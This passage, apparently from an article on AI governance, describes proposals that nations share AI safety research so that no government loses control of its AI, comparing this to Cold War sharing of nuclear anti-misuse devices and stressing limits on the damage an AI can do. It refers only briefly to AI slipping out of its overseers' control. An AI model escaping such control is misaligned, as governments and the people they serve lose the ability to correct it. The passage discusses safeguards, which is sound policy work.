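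Rendall and colleagues also want countries to share research on AI safety, since no government gains if a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Those devices hinder a rebellious officer as well as a thief, but they don't stop a leader with the authority to launch. Similarly, research that makes AI more obedient would help every government keep control of its systems without limiting what leaders could order them to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore consider good governance essential, along with methods that limit the damage an AI can do no matter who gives it orders.
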